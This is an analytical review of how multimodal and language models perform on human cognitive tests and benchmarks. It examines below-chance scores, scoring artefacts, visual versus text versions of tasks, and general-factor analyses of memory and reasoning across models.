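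On this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed both super-human memory and a memory deficit. It recalled almost all the inserted words, while people recalled about a quarter, but it did no better than people with tones and voices. Its strengths and weaknesses here were both within memory, even though models that did well on memory in RAIL also tended to do well on reasoning.

RAIL also shows how a score can fall below chance for reasons unrelated to ability. It scores most answers twice, once by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and once by having GPT-5.4 judge whether the meaning is the same. On the full set, in a task about telling similar speech sounds apart, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.7 percent by exact match and 94.8 percent by the judge. Random guesses written in the correct format would easily have scored higher than 0.7 percent. The model evidently heard the difference but phrased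 its answers in a form that the exact-match rule rejected. The other RAIL scores given here come from the judge, except those for free recall on the subset, which count the recalled words directly.

### Tests in text and in pictures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. Its benchmark, NeuroCognition, has text and image versions of each test. The paper uses it to test ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

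Raven's matrices, which the Wechsler subtest is based on, test abstract reasoning. The player sees a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and works out the rules that determine what belongs there. The image version uses shapes, and the text version uses strings of characters with rules about, for example, the number of vowels or the order of the letters. Both versions have eight options, so a random guess is right 12.5 percent of the time.

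The spatial working memory test is a search for tokens hidden in boxes. In the easy version there are eight boxes and one token at a time. Once the player finds the token, a new one appears in a box that has not yet held one. A good player avoids boxes that have already held a token and does not reopen empty ones. The score is

score = (tokens found / total tokens) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

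where an error is a needless or impossible choice of box, and 1 is a perfect score.

| | Matrices, text | Matrices, images | Easy box search, text | Easy box search, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 22% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

People showed the opposite pattern on the matrices. Nine participants averaged 43 percent on the text version, and an earlier group had averaged 81 percent on the image version. The best of the ten models on images, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, solved 49 percent. Grok 4 Fast scored at chance. Its 10 percent amounts to 14 correct answers out of 140, and guessing would average 17.5 with a standard deviation of about 4. Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4 ran without extended reasoning on this test because both had used up their allowed output while reasoning and then scored worse.

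The text and image matrices are different puzzles, so the gap might reflect their content as well as their format. Models may have had more practice with character strings than people have. The box search is a better comparison because only the display changes, not the rules or the number of boxes.

On the easy box search, nine of the ten models scored perfectly in text, and o4-mini scored 0.95. With images, o4-mini and four other models scored below 0.05. By a rough calculation from the rules, a program that opened boxes at random would score about 0.3, because it would find most of the tokens within the 64 guesses allowed. These five models therefore scored far below chance on a task they could do almost perfectly in text. Haznitrama and colleagues report that weaker models' errors with images were often basic, such as naming a box that did not exist or giving an answer that the software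 could not read. Such answers can never find a token, so they can push a score below that of random guessing.

The test measures different abilities in people and models. People usually have to remember which boxes are empty, but the researchers gave the models a record of every earlier move. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without the record and 0.98 with it. Several models scored near zero on the hard image version even with the record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have.

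That conclusion fits the people better than it fits the best models. GPT-5 had a perfect score on the hard text version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token, so it could clearly keep track of the search. It scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when text was added, so it more likely had trouble reading the state of the search from pictures. The conclusion does hold for some weaker models, since GLM-4.5V, an open model, scored only 0.54 on the hard version even in text.

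The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, measures flexibility. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. More models reached the human range on this test than on the other two. The weaker ones made most of their errors with images after they had found the rule. They either stopped following it or went back to a rule that the feedback had shown to be wrong. The record of past moves helps less in this test because it doesn't include the current rule.

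Even the strongest models were inconsistent with images. Gemini 3 Pro averaged a perfect score on the easy box search but 0.79 on the hard version, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs. It also scored 40 percent on the image matrices, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80 percent on the pattern puzzles of 2026. The models are closely related, but the puzzles differ and the 2026 set has only five options, so neither figure is a general measure of visual reasoning.

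Together with the Wechsler and RAIL results, these tests suggest that models' memory and reasoning both vary too much to support a simple contrast between strong memory and weak reasoning. Models have excelled at repeating words and digits since at least 2024, but they have been much worse at remembering tones and voices. The reasoning deficit was largest with pictures, and on the balance puzzles it disappeared within a few generations of one model family. None of these tests involved long-term memory.

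### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its designers intend. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists check both properties on a representative sample of the people who will take the test. *Position* (2025), which calls for an end to evaluating AI with human tests, objects that nobody has made these checks for machines. It mainly argues that the questions, scoring and interpretation all rest on a statistical model of human answers, so a machine's score may not mean the same thing as a person's.

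In Digit Span, for example, a person who repeats nine digits demonstrates a limited capacity that also matters for mental arithmetic and following instructions, but a model can copy the digits from its prompt without having any such capacity. Gemini Nano repeated nine digits forwards but could reverse only three, a difference that occurs in about 1 percent of people. The six multimodal models had working memory scores 64 to 100 points above their perceptual reasoning scores, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. Only about one person in a thousand has a gap that large. Because the norms include almost nobody who resembles these models, they are a poor guide to what else the models can do.

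Comparing errors is another way to check whether a test works similarly in people and machines. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends comparing how accuracy, response times and mistakes change as problems become more complex. Haznitrama and colleagues made such a comparison across the versions of their tests. The versions that people found harder were also harder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about as consistently as they were for another person. The other eight models showed no such relation, or a reversed one. The tests may therefore measure something similar in people and the two strongest models, but evidently not in the rest.

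Models may also have seen the Wechsler questions, or discussions of them, in training, since the edition that the researchers used dates from 2008. There is more concrete reason to suspect leaked answers in RAIL. On the human-tested subset, Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model from Google, scored 95 percent on questions about machine sounds, while people scored 42 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60 percent. Gemma averaged only 44 percent over all the knowledge tasks, and Jin and colleagues suspect that it had seen the answers in training. Leaked answers can explain scores that are too high, but they make the models' failures on the Wechsler picture tests harder to explain.

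Researchers can keep using human tests but write new questions, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did in 2026. New questions remove the problem of memorised answers, but it remains unclear what the test measures in a model. The team accepts that researchers should not assume abilities have the same structure in a brain and in a model. New questions also have no norms, meaning scores from a human population to compare results with, and a test loses its norms if it is changed in other ways, such as by giving the model a record of its moves. Each change that makes a test fairer or more workable for a machine therefore weakens the comparison with people, which was the main reason for choosing the test.

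Translating a test from pictures into text raises the same difficulty. Other researchers had already converted Raven's matrices into grids of digits, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* says only that this arguably preserves the reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues go further, arguing that abstract reasoning is by definition independent of format, so both of their versions must measure it. But a definition cannot establish what a particular set of puzzles measures, and people found the text version about twice as hard.

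Comparisons within one test are easier to defend because they don't assume that a model has human-like intelligence. If a model solves balance puzzles in words but fails equivalent ones in pictures, an inability to do the algebra cannot explain the failure, whether or not the puzzles measure intelligence in anyone. The objection in *Position* is therefore a strong reason not to call a model's working memory super-human based on a Wechsler percentile, but it barely weakens the finding that the model's performance depends on the input. Even a clean comparison between words and pictures, however, cannot show whether the model misread the picture or read it correctly and then failed to use what it saw.

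## Controlled experiments on why models score at or below chance

Since a model that knows nothing can still guess, a score reliably below the random baseline must have some cause other than ignorance. Possible causes include bad reasoning, misread pictures, remembered facts, harsh scoring rules and answers in the wrong format. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same.

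### How low is significantly low?

On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 correct answers. The probability of k or fewer correct answers is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(100 − i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions the guesser gets right. This gives about 2.1 percent for k = 16 and 3.8 percent for k = 17. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. That leaves 2.5 percent for low scores, so 16 or fewer correct answers is significantly below chance and 17 is not. On 20 questions, only a score of 0 or 1 qualifies. On 400, anything up to about 82 does.

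This threshold is for one model. If 100 models all guess, about two will score 16 or lower by luck. The calculation also assumes that every answer is an independent guess. A model that sees the same question in twelve layouts and picks the same option each time has effectively guessed only once.

### Remembered facts and altered pictures

When a picture shows a familiar object, a model can answer from memory instead of from the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, such as by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs or stripes. The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17 percent across seven kinds of task and 2 percent on animals' legs. About 76 percent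 of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for the puma.

The counting task has no fixed chance level because the models typed a number instead of choosing from a list. Vo and colleagues also used a yes-or-no version, where guessing would average 50 percent. For example, they showed the five-legged puma and asked whether it was an animal with four legs. The correct answer was "no" for this and every other altered picture, but the models averaged only 25 percent accuracy.

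The models also answered yes for every original picture, where yes was correct. Their accuracy was about 63 percent when original and altered pictures are weighted equally, which is above chance. The below-chance figure counts only the altered pictures, where a habit of answering yes is wrong. The models answered yes for only 75 percent of the altered pictures, compared with 100 percent of the originals, so they must have detected some of the changes. Vo and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot tell the two apart is therefore too strong.

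A model can also score at chance by repeating a habitual answer instead of guessing. Vo and colleagues showed the models classic optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal, and altered versions in which the circles really do differ. A model that always recited the textbook answer would get every original right and every altered version wrong, for an average of 50 percent. The models averaged 51 percent. They got only 24 percent of the altered versions right, which implies about 78 percent on the originals.

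*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested newer models on a similar task. It used 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and offered four possible counts for each picture, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The 16 models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 92 percent on the normal pictures and 50 percent on the altered ones. People scored 98 percent on the altered ones, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so one person would probably do a little worse.

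The models' average is twice the chance level, but most of their mistakes on altered pictures gave the usual count. That count made up 39 percent of all answers, and other wrong numbers made up 11 percent. A model can therefore have a strong bias and still beat chance, as long as it counts correctly the rest of the time. On pictures of bugs, the models gave the usual count 73 percent of the time and were right only 20 percent of the time, slightly below chance. They also did worse with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed.

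It is less clear whether the models fail to detect the change or detect it without using it in their answers. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The classifier was 95 percent accurate on the leg-counting pictures, so the encoders had captured the information. Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35 percent more weight to the parts it had to count when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly.

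The attempts to correct the habit had modest effects, though:

| Change | Gain on altered pictures, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 4.3 |
| Letting the model reason first (four open models) | 3.8 |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count (14 open models) | 3.3 |

The models lost 42 points between normal and altered pictures, so each change recovered only about a tenth of the loss. The attention figure is also on the high side, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model. Removing the background helped much more in Vo and colleagues' test, raising accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, but it also makes the picture easier to see.

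Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in their main test and tested it only in open models, so GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 may count better when they reason first. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40 percent as reasoning got longer, then fell. They attribute the fall to overthinking, but models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them.

Remembered facts can also distort answers to questions that don't involve counting. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces 45 pairs of questions in which a change to the picture reverses the right answer. In one pair, the original picture shows a bridge of constant width that seems to narrow in the distance, and in the altered picture the bridge really does narrow. GPT-4o explained the real narrowing as an illusion. Several models, including GPT-4o,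 did well on the ordinary questions but scored below chance on the altered ones.

### Another person's point of view

Li and colleagues also wrote 1,503 questions on 12 basic abilities. One ability, perspective taking, is working out what someone in a different position sees. People scored 92 percent on it, while OpenAI's o1 scored 55, GPT-4o 43 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max 28.

Even the lowest of these scores may not be below chance. The questions have two to four options, so chance is between 25 and 50 percent, but the results table lists only raw scores. Qwen-VL-Max would be slightly above chance if every question had four options, but well below it if half had two and half had four, which would put chance at 37.5 percent.

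Li and colleagues found that larger models did worse at perspective taking, which would make sense if the models shared a wrong strategy and larger ones followed it more consistently. However, some columns in their table may be in the wrong order for several open models. The table lists these models at 55 to 83 percent on perspective taking but only about 30 percent on understanding intentions, where most other models score about 80 percent.

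In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, an overlapping team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later built FlipSet, a test that has a fixed chance level and shows which wrong answer a model gives most often. They photographed a printed card with a toy monkey behind it and asked 103 models what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads 81, the options are 18 (correct), 81 (the camera's view) and two other numbers, so chance is 25 percent. The models averaged 9 percent, and 91 percent of them scored below chance. About 76 percent of all answers gave the camera's view.

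Luck cannot explain these below-chance scores. Each model answered 336 questions, made from 28 cards with the options in 12 different orders. If each question counts as a separate guess, a score of up to about 20 percent is significantly below chance. If each card counts as only one guess, the threshold drops to 2 cards out of 28, or 7 percent. The median model scored 5.4 percent, so at least half of the models scored significantly below chance even by the stricter threshold.

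A preference for one position also cannot explain why 76 percent of answers were the camera's view. The right answer appears equally often in all four positions, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 25 percent. The camera's view comes first in six of the twelve orders and never last, so the same model would choose it half the time, and no other fixed position would produce a higher share. Falcon and OmniLMM may have always chosen the first option, since they gave 25.0 percent correct answers and 50.0 percent camera views.

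The answer key is a bigger problem. It rotates the characters 180 degrees, so d becomes p and "pond" becomes "puod", which is what someone across a table would see if the card lay flat. But the card in the photographs stands upright with its back to the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank sheet or, if the card were see-through, a mirror image, in which d becomes b. In one of the published examples, the card reads q and a model answers p, the mirror image. The answer in the key is b, so the model's answer counts as wrong.

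Answering with the camera's view could even be sensible, because the question implies that the monkey sees something on the card. If both sides have the same text, the monkey sees what the camera sees. Wang, Li and colleagues report no human scores, which would have shown how people understand the question.

Wang, Li and colleagues also gave 24 models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90 percent at recognising that the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26 percent at rotating the characters and 10 percent at the full task. They conclude that models have both component abilities but cannot combine them. For the average model this is doubtful, because 26 percent is about what guessing would give on a four-option test. A model that only knew that the monkey's view differs could rule out the camera's view, guess among the other three options and score 33 percent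 on the full task. The average of 10 percent suggests that the models either did not apply that knowledge or understood the question differently.

The 103 models tested on FlipSet have up to 90 billion weights, and none belongs to the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The results therefore provide no evidence about how the leading models of 2026 would do.

### The same task in words and pictures

A model may also score at chance because it misreads the picture. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) presents SPACE, a benchmark that includes picture and text versions of many classic spatial tests. In the text versions, a grid of characters replaces the picture. In the perspective-taking test, the model sees scattered objects and must imagine standing beside one, such as a bat, and facing another, such as a book, then give the direction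 of a third.

| Percent | Chance | GPT-4o, pictures | GPT-4o, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pictures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 25 | 27 | 56 | 22 | 50 |
| Combining two grids of dots | 25 | 41 | 94 | 48 | 92 |
| Repeating taps on blocks | 25 | 68 | 83 | 57 | 98 |
| Finishing a maze | 0 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 10 |

Both models scored at chance on perspective taking with pictures and about twice as high with text, so the picture scores are little evidence of whether they could work out another viewpoint. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the picture and text versions of these four tasks closely matched. They acknowledge that text made some other tests easier, including mental rotation, where the text version used flat shapes instead of three-dimensional ones.

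Mazes were the exception. GPT-4o finished only about one in five within 250 moves, even with the whole maze available as text, but it did very well on the two tasks that require remembering positions. This is SPACE's closest parallel to OmniPlay's contrast between memory and planning. The maze scores are poor but not below chance, since random moves almost never finish a maze. The models tested date from 2024.

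Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated seeing from reasoning in another way. Their puzzles show several example pictures, and the model must find the rule behind them. In the new procedure, a model first describes each picture in words without seeing the others. A model then solves the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. Because the rule can be found only by comparing pictures, a description of a single picture should not reveal it.

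| Percent solved | Pictures alone | With the model's own descriptions | With GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming small coloured grids (GPT-4o) | 8 | 20 | – |
| Sorting line drawings by a hidden concept (GPT-4o) | 62 | 73 | – |
| Working out which objects light up a panel (LLaVA-1.5) | 22 | 35 | 83 |

In the last row, LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, was given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures and nearly matched the 93 percent that GPT-4o scored from pictures alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning in these puzzles, and its 22 percent score reflected poor vision.

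Wang, Huang and colleagues go too far in attributing the gains entirely to better perception. They instruct the model to describe features that people notice naturally, such as objects, colours and shapes. Deciding which features matter is part of solving an abstract puzzle, so the model may do some of the reasoning while describing them. Writing the descriptions also gives the model extra steps before it answers.

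The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80 percent of failures to perception. They assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, so the count leaves out any reasoning error that follows a misread picture. The results for 50 of the grid puzzles suggest that such errors were common. With descriptions, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and GPT-4o solved only 7 more puzzles.

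Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained an image-processing model from scratch on similar puzzles. It solved 60 percent of ARC-1, the first ARC benchmark, which is close to the human average. So a system can solve many of these puzzles without language. This result does not show why a language model fails at them, because the image model was also trained on ARC puzzles and adjusted to each new one.

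Wang, Huang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, which were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. Newer models often read pictures much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored the same on the balance puzzles whether they were presented in words or pictures.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Some scoring rules lower the chance level, and a harmless preference can then make a model score below it. *Winoground* (2022) tests whether models can use word order to match captions to pictures. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model rates how well each caption fits each picture, giving four ratings per item.

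To earn the text score on an item, the model must rate the right caption higher for both pictures. Random guessing achieves this a quarter of the time. A model can score far below that just by ignoring the pictures. If it always prefers the first caption, it is right about one picture in every item, or half of all single choices, but its text score is zero.

The group score is stricter because both correct pairings must be rated higher than both wrong ones. There are six ways to choose the top two of four pairings, and each is equally likely if the ratings are random, so chance is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

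*Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do, and proposes a matching score instead. The new score asks only whether the correct way of pairing the captions with the pictures has the highest total. An invented example shows the difference:

| Rating | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Caption 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

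Caption 1 belongs to picture 1, and caption 2 to picture 2. The model fails the group score because it rates caption 1 above caption 2 for picture 2. But it passes the matching score because the ratings for the correct pairing add up to 1.5, and those for the wrong pairing add up to 1.2. Its ratings therefore reflect which caption suits which picture, even though it generally rates caption 1 higher.

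The argument is sound, but the two scores have different chance levels. Random ratings pass the group score about 17 percent of the time and the matching score half the time, so a rise from 17 to 50 percent after switching to the matching score would show no ability. Matching also relies on each caption belonging to exactly one picture, and someone choosing between two captions for a single picture cannot use that fact. The group score measures whether the ratings are reliable enough for that person, while the matching score is a better measure of whether the model has any grasp of word order.

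Multiple-choice tests can have the same problem. To control for a preference for one position, some researchers ask each question several times with the options rotated, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, a guesser would pass one question in 256, and a model that always chose the first option would pass none. Li and colleagues therefore averaged over the rotations, which keeps chance at 25 percent.

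### Answers in the wrong format

Scoring programs usually count unreadable answers as wrong. If a share f of a guesser's answers to four-option questions is unreadable, the expected score falls from 25 percent to 25 × (1 − f) percent. Li and colleagues found that a program that accepted only exact matches with an option failed to read 53 percent of the models' answers, which would reduce a guesser's score to about 12 percent. Their final method, which combined fixed patterns with the judgment of several language models, failed on 6.5 percent. They also excluded 12 models whose answers were still unreadable too often.

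Format errors cannot explain FlipSet's average of 9 percent, since only 1.6 percent of answers were invalid. Other low scores are harder to interpret. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, scored 10.5 percent on the text version of SPACE's perspective-taking test, where chance is 25 percent. It would get this score if 58 percent of its answers were unreadable and the rest were guesses, or if it made a consistent mistake about directions. A count of invalid answers would help decide between these explanations.

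In games, repeating a useless move can have the same effect, as it may have done in lmgame-Bench's 2048 and OmniPlay's squad game.

### Which low scores are evidence about reasoning?

These causes make many of the below-chance scores from games and psychological tests weaker evidence of poor reasoning. Models did far better on NeuroCognition's box search when it was presented as text, and GPT-4o did better in KidGym's hardest maze when it could write out its reasoning. The low scores on these two tests therefore don't show that the models were incapable of the reasoning involved.

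The results on altered pictures are harder to dismiss, because a model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma has failed to check an expectation against the evidence, which is part of reasoning. But it is a small part, and quite different from planning a route or discovering a rule. A similar failure might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than random play in the KidGym maze where a key of one colour opens a door of another. It may have kept taking keys to doors of the same colour. Counting how often it took a key to the wrong door would test this.

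FlipSet shows that many open models strongly prefer the camera's view. Whether this is a reasoning error depends on what the question means, so the test needs a corrected answer key and human scores before its results can count as evidence of faulty reasoning.

A model that cannot plan has no particular reason to do worse than a random player. The best evidence of weak reasoning therefore comes from scores that are low but not below chance, and that stay low when the model gets the task in text and a record of its moves. Examples are the zeros in Sokoban that persisted with both aids, and GPT-4o's failures in SPACE's text mazes. Those results come from older models, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the best models of 2026 no longer have this weakness in text-based games.

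## Statistics across models: whether memory and reasoning rise together

Experiments on single tasks can show why a model fails, but not whether models that remember well also tend to reason well. To find out, researchers compare many models' scores on many tests. A model that does better than others on one test usually does better on most of the other tests too. This seems to contradict the claim that models combine strong memory with weak reasoning.

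### Memory and reasoning scores in small samples

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. OmniPlay's hardest memory and strategy games provide a small example, scored on the NPS scale, where 0 is random play and 100 is the human average.

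| | Icon sequence | Squad command |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 399.2 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | −1.7 | 11.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | −2.5 | −21.5 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | −2.5 | 8.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | −2.5 | −49.2 |

The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are a model's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the six models, 78.6 and 15.1. This gives 32,369 / √(128,972 × 12,330), or about 0.81. The model with super-human memory was also the best commander.

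Six models are weak evidence, especially when one of them is extreme. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributes 72 percent of the sum in the correlation's numerator. The correlation is still 0.78 without it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash then becomes the extreme case. The other four models all scored about zero on the icons, so their memory scores hardly vary. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.81 in a sample of six is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.98. The correlation may reflect only that two of Google's commercial models beat four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, at both games.

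RAIL, the audio benchmark, has a larger sample of 26 models. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.798 between reasoning and memory, the highest for any two of their five abilities. The same formula gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Jin and colleagues suggest that both abilities rely on drawing inferences in several steps. But larger and better-trained models could also do better at both for unrelated reasons. The open models range from 167 million to 33.5 billion weights, and the commercial models averaged 65 percent overall, compared with 46 percent for the open ones.

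The link looks weaker in NeuroCognition. Across the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the image versions of the hard box search and the matrices correlate at only about 0.36. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be zero or 0.8.

### How researchers extract a general factor

With more than two tests, researchers look for a single dimension that summarises the whole table of scores. The simplest method has four steps.

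1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. From each score, subtract the test's average over all the models, then divide by the test's standard deviation. Each number now shows only how far a model is above or below the other models.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
4. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component.

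If all the tests count positively towards this component, and it accounts for much of the variation in the table, researchers call it a general factor. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, and r is not negative, its share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For OmniPlay's two games, this gives (1 + 0.81) / 2, or about 91 percent. Two unrelated tests would give 50 percent, so 91 percent is weaker evidence of a general factor than it sounds. Researchers therefore often run the same calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than the random ones.

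Factor analysis is a related method that allows for error. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes its basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its hidden abilities, L is the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each ability) and e is the remainder. Factor analysis tends to give lower percentages than principal components because it separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one.

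### What the larger studies found

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind, though it covers only language models. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and analyzed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The correlations between scores on different tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on different mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

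The factor may be stronger in models partly because their scores contain less noise. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. They also point out that their tests were less varied than a full human test battery. They had no test of spatial ability, and they left out memory span because researchers had no standard test of it for language models.

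Later studies found the same pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. AA-LCR, the benchmark closest to in-context memory, had a loading of 0.875 on that factor, about average for the ten. But AA-LCR also requires reasoning over long documents, so its loading cannot show whether memory by itself rises with reasoning.

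In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

The clearest result for multimodal models comes from *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real-world videos. The questions fall into six categories, such as how objects change shape and what people are trying to do. All 15 correlations between categories were positive, with a median of 0.85, and one component accounted for 96.6 percent of the variance. That share is higher than the roughly 88 percent the formula above would give for correlations of that size. The correlations compare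 ranks, however, so a few models with very low scores may have raised the share.

| | Models | Tests or categories | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Gu and colleagues | 27 | 6 | 97% |

The first component's share of the variance is largest in the studies with the fewest tests, and Gu and colleagues' six categories all use the same kind of video question. The share was lower, at about half, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a broader set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). That figure may be a little high, because Epoch AI filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which can make the scores look more orderly than they are.

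The number of factors also depends on the sample. Kearns reviews a 2023 analysis led by Ryan Burnell that found three factors in 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found one factor, and the *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that such studies do not meet the conditions for factor analysis, which include having tests that cover most aspects of intelligence.

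### What remains after removing the general factor

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and completing long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness". It separates developers with different priorities and has no obvious connection to memory.

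The variation that Krakauer found after removing the general factor is closer to the contrast between memory and reasoning. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions rose together, as did scores on school arithmetic and programming, but scores in one pair tended to fall as scores in the other rose. He interprets these negative correlations as evidence that the general factor hides specialised abilities.

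However, the method itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so after it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. If these scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their correlations must average about −1/4. Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The negative average is therefore not meaningful, though the way the benchmarks pair up may be.

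Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He suggests that how deeply models search for answers and how broadly they recall facts now vary separately. But the later group contains only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the largest would have a large share even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

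### Why every model can be uneven in the same way

A correlation compares models with one another, whereas a capability profile compares each model with people. The two can therefore look completely different, as in this invented example:

| | Memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 20 |
| Model B | 140 | 40 |
| Model C | 160 | 60 |
| Human average | 100 | 100 |

The correlation between memory and planning across the three models is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is better than people at memory and worse at planning. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's planning score would leave the correlation unchanged. Calculating a general factor starts with subtracting each test's average across the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

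Real models show the same combination. In the 2024 Wechsler study, all the multimodal models scored well above the human average on working memory and well below it on perceptual reasoning. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues note that this visual weakness was the same across developers and versions. In Gu and colleagues' video test, where one component explains nearly all the differences between models, the best model scored 57 percent and people averaged 91 percent. The 11 people had helped build the benchmark, so their scores may be somewhat high, but even the lowest was 85 percent.

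*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) adds groups of people, such as average adults and subject experts, to the comparison as extra test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the paper uses four scales, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

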